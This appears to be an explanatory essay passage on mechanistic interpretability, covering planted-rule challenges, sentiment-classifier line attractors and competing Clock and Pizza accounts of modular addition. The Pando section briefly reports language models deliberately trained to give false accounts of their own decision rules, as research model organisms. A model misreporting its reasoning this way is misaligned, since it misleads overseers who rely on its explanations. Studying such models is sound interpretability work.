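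Why can't one work back from the lists to the program? A small invented grid shows the problem. Suppose the hidden rule is "output 1 if *x* times *y* is at least 8", and training covers only 12 of the 25 cells:

| | *y* = 1 | *y* = 2 | *y* = 3 | *y* = 4 | *y* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1 | ? | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| *x* = 2 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? | 1 |
| *x* = 3 | ? | 0 | ? | 1 | ? |
| *x* = 4 | 0 | ? | 1 | ? | 1 |
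| *x* = 5 | ? | 1 | ? | 1 | ? |

A network could fill each gap with the most common label among the neighbouring cells, choosing 1 when there is a tie. It would get 23 of the 25 cells right without doing any multiplication, and would wrongly output 1 at (1, 5) and (5, 1), where the product is 5. Someone who studied its outputs carefully would conclude that it outputs 1 when *x* + *y* is at least 6. That description matches all 25 outputs, but it is not the hidden rule.

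Stored lists don't help either. The lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 produce the sum rule, and lists of logarithms produce the product rule, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original numbers. But training stops adjusting the lists once they fit the 12 labels, and many other lists fit those labels equally well.

A network trained on labels from a one-sentence rule therefore may not have a one-sentence description, let alone one that matches the rule. The number-pair network's mechanism fits in a sentence if we leave out what the lists contain: "It looks up two numbers, adds them, compares the total with a threshold, and does this twice." But that sentence is generic, like the one about the texture network. Predicting an answer also requires the four lists, which hold about 450 numbers.

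### What Casper and the solvers made of it

Casper calls the digit challenge a clear win for the field because the network had developed a coherent and easily explained solution, even though nobody had chosen the task to produce one. He declared the number-pair challenge solved "with an asterisk", and its transformer made him more pessimistic. The transformer seemed to label points by interpolating from nearby ones, and he warns against assuming that networks generally discover neat programs. He also doubts that studying a network will reliably teach people about its subject, because someone can understand a network very well without learning the rule behind the data.

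Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider this a failure, because they wanted to know what the network does, and they did not expect the original program to improve predictions of the network's behaviour. That seems the right priority for anyone who has to rely on a classifier, but it is less helpful to a biologist who hopes to learn about promoters.

Casper was still puzzled that the network reproduced the irregular bars very well but made its mistakes near the curves. The stored lists may explain this. A bar depends only on *x*, and the network saw dozens of training pairs for each *x*, so it could store a jagged pattern as easily as a smooth one. But the exact place where a curve crosses a row depends on both numbers, and the network may never have seen the cells on either side of the crossing.

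### A rival explanation of the same network

Later in 2023, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* offered a different account of the transformer. Every row of the grid follows one of six patterns, such as all 0s, or 0s and then 1s. Row 30, for example, switches from 0 to 1 after *y* = 20. The post argues that the network builds these patterns from a few basic operations, such as "push the right-hand part of this row towards 0". Four neurons, selected from 1,024 for this purpose, reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers.

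The accounts differ on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced the attention of all eight heads (parallel units) with fixed averages. The network's answers stayed the same in 92.9% of cases, and they expected to find nothing interesting in the rest. In the rival post, leaving just two heads untouched raised the figure to 98.9%, which suggests that those heads do something systematic, probably carrying information about *y*. The accounts may be compatible on other points, since the lists describe what goes into the neurons and the row patterns describe what comes out. Neither account is short. The row account still needs a pattern and up to two switching points for each of 113 rows.

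The post also points out that if the rival account is right and the earlier one wrong, causal scrubbing approved a wrong explanation. Redwood Research had warned that this could happen. For instance, the method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so it would not have caught the mistake about pulse and temperature in the clinic network. Later comments from the method's developers were also sceptical, and included an admission of being "pretty confused" about how to interpret its scores. Buck Shlegeris said that poor scores for their own explanations had helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research.

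Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the simpler swapping tests that many researchers use in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of equally large "circuits", subsets of a network's connections that are supposed to explain a behaviour. For each circuit, they replaced everything outside it with values from other inputs and scored how closely the output probabilities matched the intact network's. In ten networks with known mechanisms, the circuit that reproduced fewer of the network's answers on new inputs got the better score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs. Replacing the values with zeros was often far worse, with error rates up to 70%, which fits the trouble Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had with zeroing. Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacements, which create unusual conditions for the parts left in place. Causal scrubbing restricts its swaps more carefully,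 but it also combines values that never occur together in normal use.

### Planting rules on a larger scale

Casper's challenges involved only two networks and two rules, too few to show how often a rule can be recovered. Larger tests followed. In 2024, an automated method called MIPS extracted working solutions from small networks on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, according to IAIFI, a physics and AI institute.

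In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in 720 copies of a small language model. Each copy makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Its planted rule is a decision tree that reaches an answer after one to four questions. An AI system sees ten of the copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and writes down a rule in plain language. Another AI system then applies that rule to new cases. The score measures how well the resulting answers match the copy's, but the test includes only cases where the copy follows its planted rule, so it cannot show whether a description predicts the copy's mistakes.

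The table gives the scores for copies that were not trained to explain themselves. The best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each fact pushes the decision one way or the other.

| Questions per decision | Questions in the whole tree | Ten decisions only | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 7 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
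| 4 | 15 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

The deepest trees give the more common answer up to 60% of the time, so the results in the last row are little better than guessing. Part of the reason is that a tree with four questions per decision has 16 endpoints, and ten decisions can reach at most ten of them. The tools were better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the full rule. Apart from the gradient-based tools, most added almost nothing to what the ten decisions already showed.

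Zhong and colleagues also trained some copies to state their true rule when asked for a reason, and others to state a false one. Asking the honest copies gave 81.8% fidelity, better than any tool that examined the network's internals. Asking the misleading copies gave 73.1%, slightly worse than not asking.

Results like these may depend on how the rule was trained into the network. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando copies and found that training on one-word answers had damaged their general abilities. One copy gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. They then planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate values into words, tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the copies that had regained the most general ability. Some of the tool's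 apparent failures may therefore have come from the damage rather than from the rule being hard to find.

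## A review classifier that keeps a running score of good and bad words

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained networks to sort ordinary reviews into positive and negative. They concluded that nearly all of the networks worked by "simply counting the number of positive and negative words used". They had started without knowing whether a simple rule existed, whereas the people who tried to explain Casper's digit network knew that its labels followed a one-sentence rule.

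The networks were recurrent, a standard design for text before transformers took over. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates after each word. If *h*ₜ is the state after word number *t*, and *x*ₜ is that word coded as numbers, then

*h*ₜ = *F*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

with the same *F* at every step. After the last word, a weighted sum of the state gives a single logit, and the review counts as positive if the logit is above zero.

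The researchers trained a plain ("vanilla") network and three designs with gates, which control how much of the old state survives each update. Their main example is the LSTM, one of the gated designs. The individual numbers in its state rise and fall with no obvious pattern. But over 1,000 Yelp reviews, two or three directions captured about 90% of the variation in the state, a far larger share than in an untrained network.

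### States that stay put

A marble in a straight, level gutter rolls down from the sides to the bottom, but it can rest anywhere along the bottom. A push along the gutter moves it to a new resting place, so its position records the sum of all the pushes so far. Each resting place is a fixed point, and the whole line of them is a line attractor.

The researchers looked for fixed points in the network, which are states *h*\* that hardly change when the input is blank, so that *h*\* ≈ *F*(*h*\*, 0). They started from states that had occurred during real reviews and adjusted each one to make the change as small as possible. This gave about 500 points for each design. In the LSTM, these points lay along a slightly curved line, and moving along it raises or lowers the logit.

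The next step was to see what a word does to a state near the line. *F* is complicated, but over short distances a smooth function is nearly linear. If Δ*h* is the state's distance from a fixed point, then

Δ*h*ₜ ≈ *A* Δ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ

Here *A* determines how much of the old displacement carries over, and *B* determines how the new word shifts the state. After *k* more words, what remains of a word *x* is

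*A*ᵏ*Bx* = λ₁ᵏ *c*₁*r*₁ + λ₂ᵏ *c*₂*r*₂ + …

Each *r* is a direction, *c* is how far the word pushes the state in that direction, and λ is the number the push is multiplied by at every step. The push lasts forever if λ is exactly 1, and otherwise fades with a time constant of τ = 1/|ln |λ|| words.

The slowest direction in the LSTM had a time constant (τ) of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the first word's effect would keep 84% of its strength at τ = 1,000, 17% at τ = 100 and practically none at τ = 5. The slowest direction is therefore the best one for keeping a running total, and it pointed along the line of fixed points. Positive words moved the state one way along this line, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

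Here is the process for an invented review, "Extremely good soup and not bad bread, but an awful waiter", with invented scores:

| Words read | Push along the line | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely | 0 | 0 |
| good | +1 | 1 |
| soup and not | 0 | 1 |
| bad | −1 | 0 |
| bread, but an | 0 | 0 |
| awful | −2 | −2 |
| waiter | 0 | −2 |

The review ends at −2, so the answer is "negative", although the diner liked both the soup and the bread.

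### How much does counting explain?

One can turn the one-sentence description into a classifier of its own. A "bag-of-words" model learns a score for every word, adds up the scores and ignores the order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues give these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Data set | Bag of words | Vanilla | UGRNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (500,000 reviews) | 93.37 | 92.96 | 95.67 | 95.84 | 95.05 |
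| IMDB (50,000 film reviews) | 88.53 | 87.08 | 87.96 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| Stanford Sentiment (11,855 sentences) | 79.74 | 78.09 | 77.74 | 80.25 | 80.09 |

On IMDB, counting words is more accurate than all four networks. On Yelp, the best network, a GRU, is more accurate than counting by about 2.5 percentage points. If half the Yelp reviews are positive, counting achieves about 95% of the GRU's improvement over guessing.

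These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but the error rates again limit what the fidelity can be. The bag of words is wrong on 6.63% of Yelp reviews and the GRU on 4.16%, so the two must agree on between 89% and 98% of reviews.

The evidence that the network gets its answers by counting is the line of fixed points and the way words move the state along it. However, although the linear approximation was off by only about 10% at each step, the errors accumulated over a whole review, and it classified much worse than the real LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the researchers blame the accumulated errors rather than the idea of adding. Their explanation is plausible, but they never reproduced the network's answers by running the mechanism they had inferred from it.

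### A second sentence for "not" and "very"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied the part of the GRU's accuracy on Yelp reviews that word counting doesn't explain. Shuffling the words in each test review lowered the network's accuracy by about 4 points, to roughly the level of word counting, which shows that it was making some use of word order.

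The researchers first made up a tiny language in which "extremely" doubled the score of the next word and "not" reversed the scores of the next four. In a network trained on this language, these modifiers pushed the state off the line. While the state was off the line, the next word moved it differently along the line's direction.

From this, they knew what to look for in the Yelp network. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they measured how much the word changed *B*, the network's response to the next word. Most words changed it very little. The words that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

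To see what a modifier *m* does to a following word *x*, they calculated

effect = *w* · (*B*ₘ − *B*)*x*

where *B*ₘ is the response just after the modifier and *w* holds the weights that turn the state into the logit. They did this for 100 positive and 100 negative words. After "the", the effects were close to zero. "Extremely" strengthened both kinds of word, while "not" made positive words more negative and negative words more positive. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the sideways movement, and the movement faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words.

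The description now needs a second sentence: "Words such as 'not' reverse the next few words, and words such as 'very' strengthen them." Under the rules of the made-up language, "good" in the restaurant review adds 2 and "bad" adds 1. "Awful" still subtracts 2 because it comes five words after "not", just beyond the words it affects. The total is +1, so the answer changes to "positive".

An intervention test supports the second sentence. After every word, the researchers removed the part of the state that lay in the main modifier directions. Accuracy fell about as much as it had with shuffled words, but removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

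They also found two smaller exceptions. The network's starting state acts like an intensifier, so the first words of a review count for more. The last 20 or so words also count for more, because part of each word's effect on the score normally fades, and the review ends before theirs can. In a test set of about 40,000 reviews, disabling the first effect reduced the number of correct answers by 68, and disabling the second reduced it by 20.

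The researchers then added the exceptions to the bag-of-words model one by one. (Its starting accuracy differs slightly from the 2019 figure.)

| Model | Yelp accuracy | Share of the gap to the GRU closed | Learned scores per vocabulary word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up word scores | 93.57% | 0% | 1 |
| Let 400 modifiers scale the words after them | 94.76% | 52% | 1 |
| Give words separate scores for use after modifiers | 95.40% | 81% | 4 |
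| Treat the start and end of a review separately | 95.63% | 91% | 6 |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% | – |

The second sentence alone closes about half the gap and adds only 800 numbers, two for each modifier. Closing most of the rest requires new scores for every word in the vocabulary, because modifiers don't affect all words alike. For example, "not awful" is fainter praise than "awesome", and "zero" matters mainly in front of "stars". These changes add only a sentence or two to the English description but make the table of numbers behind it six times as large. The final model and the GRU could still disagree on as many as 8.5% of reviews.

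### More than two classes

A line can store one running score. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, studied networks that choose between several classes. With three news topics, the fixed points filled a rough triangle with one topic at each corner, and a word like "football" moved the network's state towards "Sports". With four topics, the fixed points formed a tetrahedron.

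In general, *N* classes need *N* − 1 dimensions. Adding 5 to every class's score would leave the decision unchanged, so the network only has to track the differences. In networks trained on made-up languages with up to ten classes, *N* − 1 directions captured more than 95% of the variation. One sentence describes all these cases: "It keeps a running score for each topic and picks the highest."

Networks that predicted star ratings kept the score on a plane rather than on a single line divided into five ranges. The plane's two directions roughly tracked how good or bad the words were and how strong they were. "Okay" counted as evidence for three stars, whereas a simple tally of good and bad words would ignore it. "Horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". When a text could have several labels at once, each label needed its own score, so the scores formed a square for two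 labels and a cube for three.

Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from how often each word appeared in each class of the training data. Training settings also affected the shapes, since a strong penalty on large weights could flatten them. Researchers still analyse recurrent networks this way. For example, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the method to networks that identify what a user wants.

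### What the researchers already knew

The 2019 team recognised a line attractor because they knew the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a state changes over time. Neuroscientists had already used line attractors. H. S. Seung, for instance, used one in 1996 to explain how the brain keeps the eyes still. So the team could write down in advance what a line attractor should look like and check each point. They also knew that word counting works well on reviews, and used a word-counting model to choose the positive and negative words for their tests.

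The made-up language in the follow-up drew on knowledge of how negation and emphasis work. But the search for modifiers in the real network did not rely on a list from a grammar book, so it could find "zero".

The reader's knowledge matters just as much. "It looks up a number for each word and adds the numbers" would be as generic as the description of Casper's number-pair network. Adding that the numbers measure how good or bad each word is makes the description specific, because an English speaker can roughly guess the scores of most common words in the 90,000-word vocabulary. Nobody could guess the number-pair network's lists from what they already know.

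### What current language models do instead

Current language models can classify sentiment without training on the task. *NEPSEE* (2026) reports scores of 0.882 to 0.896 (1 is perfect) for Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models on Nepali sentences with three possible labels. The best model based on word frequencies scored 0.766, so counting words leaves far more unexplained there than it did on Yelp.

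These models are transformers, which can look back at all the earlier words and do not have to compress a text into one running state. They may still keep something like a running score. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that removing a single "sentiment direction" everywhere in a model cut its accuracy on film reviews by 38 points, to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model seems to have stored interim sentiment there. In Llama models, *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found that sentiment was easiest to read from the middle layers, and easier to read from all the words combined than from the last word alone.

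In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the difference between positive and negative text one direction captures. They used positive and negative versions of 221 events, written in eight styles, such as formal or child-friendly. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference between positive and negative pointed almost the same way in new texts as in the texts used to find it. But for a typical individual pair, that direction held only 17% to 30% of the squared difference, and part of the rest depended on tone and audience. The two texts in a pair also differ in wording, so these percentages don't measure how much of a positive-or-negative decision the direction explains. When Du and colleagues changed the tone of Llama's writing by adjusting the part outside that direction, 98.7% of the outputs kept the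 requested sentiment.

Negation in large language models looks less like negation in the recurrent networks. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied factual prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…". Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B mostly build a new representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They also suppress the negated idea, but more weakly. Across six open models, accuracy on negated prompts was only 45% to 58%. The later layers were promoting words merely associated with the negated one, and switching off attention in those layers raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%.

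It is less clear where in a model this happens, even in the small, old GPT-2. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, found that the first four of its twelve layers register sentiment words regardless of context and the last four do most of the adjusting for negation and sarcasm. That would fit the two-sentence description, but *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), using a different measure, places negation around layers four and five. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, reports that three small models process bad news in early layers and good news much later. The method picks the layer that raises a positivity score most. Bad news lowers that score, so unless the sign is reversed for bad news, the method would pick the layer where bad news matters least.

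Studies of emotion in language models have found a plane much like the one for star ratings. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), the main dimensions of these representations are how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found emotions arranged in a circle on such a plane, where their positions correlated at 0.97 with the language model's own ratings of pleasantness and 0.87 with its ratings of intensity. These correlations show that the model's internal values agree with its answers, but not necessarily with how people would rate the emotions.

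## A network that adds on a clock face, and the competing accounts of how

On a clock face, 10 plus 3 makes 1. The same arithmetic works with any whole number *p* in place of 12. The answer is the remainder when the sum of two numbers between 0 and *p* − 1 is divided by *p*. A network can learn this as a classification task, as in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026). The input is a pair of numbers, and each of the *p* possible remainders is a class.

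Researchers can test one of these networks on every possible pair of numbers, which they couldn't do with restaurant reviews, and many networks get every pair right. For those networks, the sentence "It outputs the remainder of *a* + *b*" has a fidelity of 100%. But it doesn't describe how the networks compute the remainder, which researchers have disagreed about since 2023.

### Turning numbers into rotations

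Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with *p* = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Their account fits in a sentence: the network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations, and picks the answer that matches the result.

The number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. Here *k* is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 wind around the circle. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. To add two angles *A* and *B*, it can use the school formulas

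cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

It then compares the total with the angle of every candidate answer *c*. Doing this at several frequencies and adding up the results gives

logit for *c* = Σ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

where αₖ is the weight of frequency *k*. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right remainder. Here is the calculation for 5 + 4 with *p* = 7, where the right answer is 2, using two frequencies of equal weight:

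| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone would score the right answer highest, but only 0.38 above the nearest wrong one. The nearest wrong answer differs between the two frequencies, so adding their scores widens the gap to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters more when *p* is large. With *p* = 113, the gap from a single frequency would be only 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

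Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The weights that encode the input numbers had sizeable waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly worsened the network's performance, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%. Like the rules extracted from the promoter network, the formula therefore describes a slightly simplified version of the network.

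The sentence was true for only part of training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies. It started to get other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes. The network therefore gave the same answers on the training pairs first by one mechanism and later by another.

These tests are good evidence that the network uses circles, and they identify which ones, but they are weaker evidence about how it combines two points on a circle.

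### Clock or Pizza?

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer with *p* = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that it always mixed the two numbers equally. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that the two versions combined them differently.

Nanda and colleagues' account is known as the "Clock". It requires multiplying values that come from *a* by values that come from *b*, as in the school trigonometry formulas for adding angles. Ordinary attention can do this because it scales each value it passes on by an amount that depends on other values in the input.

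The "Pizza" method only needs to average the two points. On a 12-hour face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and 1 + 3 = 4. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8, and 7 + 9 = 16, which is also 4 on the clock. Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other, the network has to treat opposite directions alike. An absolute value does that, and neurons that replace negative totals with zero can easily compute it, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

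Averaging has a weakness. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. An odd *p* has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. The two formulas for one frequency differ only in this respect:

Clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

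The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is the same for every candidate *c*, so at a single frequency both formulas favour the same answer unless the factor is zero. To tell the formulas apart, one has to look at the sizes of the logits, or at what happens when part of the network is missing.

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the logits' response to small changes in *a* and in *b* | 99.4% | 33.4% |
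| Spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to its spread among all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

An average weights its two inputs equally, so a small change to either should have the same effect, and with fixed attention it nearly does. A low number in the second row means that the size of the logit depends mostly on the difference between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts.

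The clearest test was to leave the fixed-attention network with a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, which shows that a formula can account for most of the variance while describing the wrong mechanism.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention gradually between fixed and ordinary. One-layer networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, stored the numbers in circles clean enough to meet the study's cut-off. Some of the rest put the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. The cut-off was strict,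 so some networks that missed it may have stored the numbers in near-circles. Still, the rotation sentence may not describe most networks that solve the task.

### Does any network really use the Clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined the totals going into the neurons, before the neurons cut off negative values, in networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. If attention had already added the angles, the points for all the pairs would lie on a circle. Instead they filled a disc, which is what averaging produces, in both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

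The larger comparison is not fully independent because, to analyse so many networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assumed that the total going into each neuron is one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, which excludes a product of the two. The disc in the downloaded network does not rely on this assumption, so it is stronger evidence. The disc suggests that this network had not finished adding the angles before the neurons. It does not explain why small changes to *a* and *b* affect the network's logits so differently, or why the right answer's logit depends so little on *a* − *b*.

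They also found a third arrangement, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Each number has a position on its own circle, and the possible pairs of positions form the surface of a doughnut. In these networks, the neurons' total activity hardly depends on *a* − *b*.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a similar network can do the task. Each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, with independent random starting points, and sets negative totals to zero. As the number of neurons grows, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1. On average, each neuron's contribution to the logit depends only on *a* + *b* − *c*, as in the Clock formula, although no step multiplies *a*'s values by *b*'s. So logits without the Pizza's extra factor would not prove that a network adds angles the way the Clock does.

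### Narrowing down the answer

A different account starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about splitting a remainder problem into smaller ones. To find the remainder when 7 + 12 is divided by 15, one can work with 3 and 5 separately. The sum, 19, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, only 4 leaves both remainders, so the answer is 4.

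This doesn't work directly when *p* is prime, because a prime has no smaller factors to use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, and numbers that are close together on the circle form a group. In the table for 5 + 4, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at *k* = 1, and 2, 5 and 6 at *k* = 2. Only 2, the correct answer, is in both groups.

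How many frequencies does a network need for this? McCracken and colleagues prove that, if it picks *m* frequencies at random and weights them equally, then

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

is enough for the right answer to beat every other by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, where *n* is the number of classes. Put in *n* = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.25, and nine frequencies are enough. With a million classes, 21 are enough. The numbers of frequencies that they found in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

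The other main evidence from McCracken and colleagues is a replacement test. In networks without attention, they replaced the input to each neuron with simple waves fitted to it, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. Deeper transformers needed extra terms after the first layer. With *n* = 66, which has factors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that match the factors, as the exact theorem would suggest. But they often learned just one such frequency alongside others that did not match, and neurons with matching and non-matching frequencies behaved in much the same way. This led McCracken and colleagues to propose the approximate version.

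McCracken and colleagues describe the neurons with sums of waves and Nanda and colleagues with products, but these apparently contradictory descriptions could both be right about the same neuron. McCracken and colleagues fitted the neurons' totals before the cut-off, while Nanda and colleagues fitted the values after it. Cutting off the negative part of a sum of waves can produce something close to a product.

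### Can one sentence cover them all?

McCracken and colleagues regard the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out their more general algorithm. The common part could be summarised as "It gives each number a position on several circles and picks the answer that best fits all of them." This is true of the Clock, the Pizza and the doughnut because it leaves out the step on which they differ. A reader therefore could not use it to predict, for example, that a Pizza network with one circle will fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other on that circle.

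The sentence should also refer to "several" circles, not "a few". In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons and *p* = 23, and it used all 11 possible frequencies. Both this network and Nanda and colleagues' transformer receive each number as a list of zeros with a single 1. The transformer converts that list into a code it learns in training, whereas in He, Wang and colleagues' network the list goes straight to the neurons. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer use far fewer frequencies if they can learn their own code for the numbers, but the researchers do not know why.

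He and colleagues describe each neuron as casting a vote at one frequency. The neurons' waves start at points spread evenly around the circle, so most of the errors in the votes cancel. But some do not. For an idealised version of the network, in which neurons square their totals instead of cutting them off, He and colleagues prove that the logit for *c* is proportional to

−1 + (*p*/2)·[*c* = *a* + *b*] + (*p*/4)·[*c* = 2*a*] + (*p*/4)·[*c* = 2*b*]

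Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true, counting only remainders after division by *p*, and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 10 with *p* = 23, the right answer, 13, scores 10.5. The doubles of the two inputs, 6 and 20, score 4.75 each, and every other candidate scores −1. The false peaks at 6 and 20 come from the Pizza's extra factor, which is squared here. Multiplying the main wave by this squared factor produces three waves. One peaks at *a* + *b*, and the other two, half as tall, peak at 2*a* and 2*b*.

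The false peaks never determine the network's answer, so a description of its answers can ignore them. But someone predicting which mistakes a damaged network would make would need to know about them, and couldn't infer them from the sentence about circles.

When He and colleagues replaced the cut-off in a trained network with an absolute value or a square, its accuracy stayed at 100%. With *x* or *x*³, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 classes. The function must treat positive and negative totals at least partly alike, but its exact shape hardly matters. The waves may not need to be smooth either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves, which jump between two levels, also approach perfect accuracy as they get wider.

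"It adds the numbers on circles" is therefore a fair description of many of these networks, even though "It multiplies sines and cosines" may be false of them. Neither sentence is needed to know what a network will answer, but predicting the effect of removing a circle requires more detail than the first sentence gives.

### Turning an account into a proof

Knowing what share of the logits a formula explains guarantees nothing about the rest. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test, using the account of a network to prove that the network is accurate. Running the network on every input is always a valid proof and requires no understanding, but a correct account should let the proof skip most of the inputs. Wherever the account leaves something out, the proof must assume the worst case. *Evaluating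 Explanations* (2025) describes this more generally as measuring both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

Their test case was a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The network is a small transformer, and the short description is "It attends mostly to the largest number and copies it". There are 16.8 million possible inputs. Averages over 151 trained networks were:

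| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole description | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because if a network of this design is correct on a set of simpler inputs, it must also be correct on mixtures of them. The third also relies on attention rising steadily with the size of the number.

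The guarantee falls from one row to the next, even though the network gets no worse, because the description treats many small values as noise and the proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the wrong direction at once. In reality they mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues could find no short reason why they must, and suspect that often there isn't one. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the description matched a network's weights more closely.

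In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Pizza networks with *p* = 59. Earlier researchers had said that the neurons double an angle, turning the direction of the halfway point into the direction of the answer. Their evidence was that the neurons did this on every input, but nobody had explained how.

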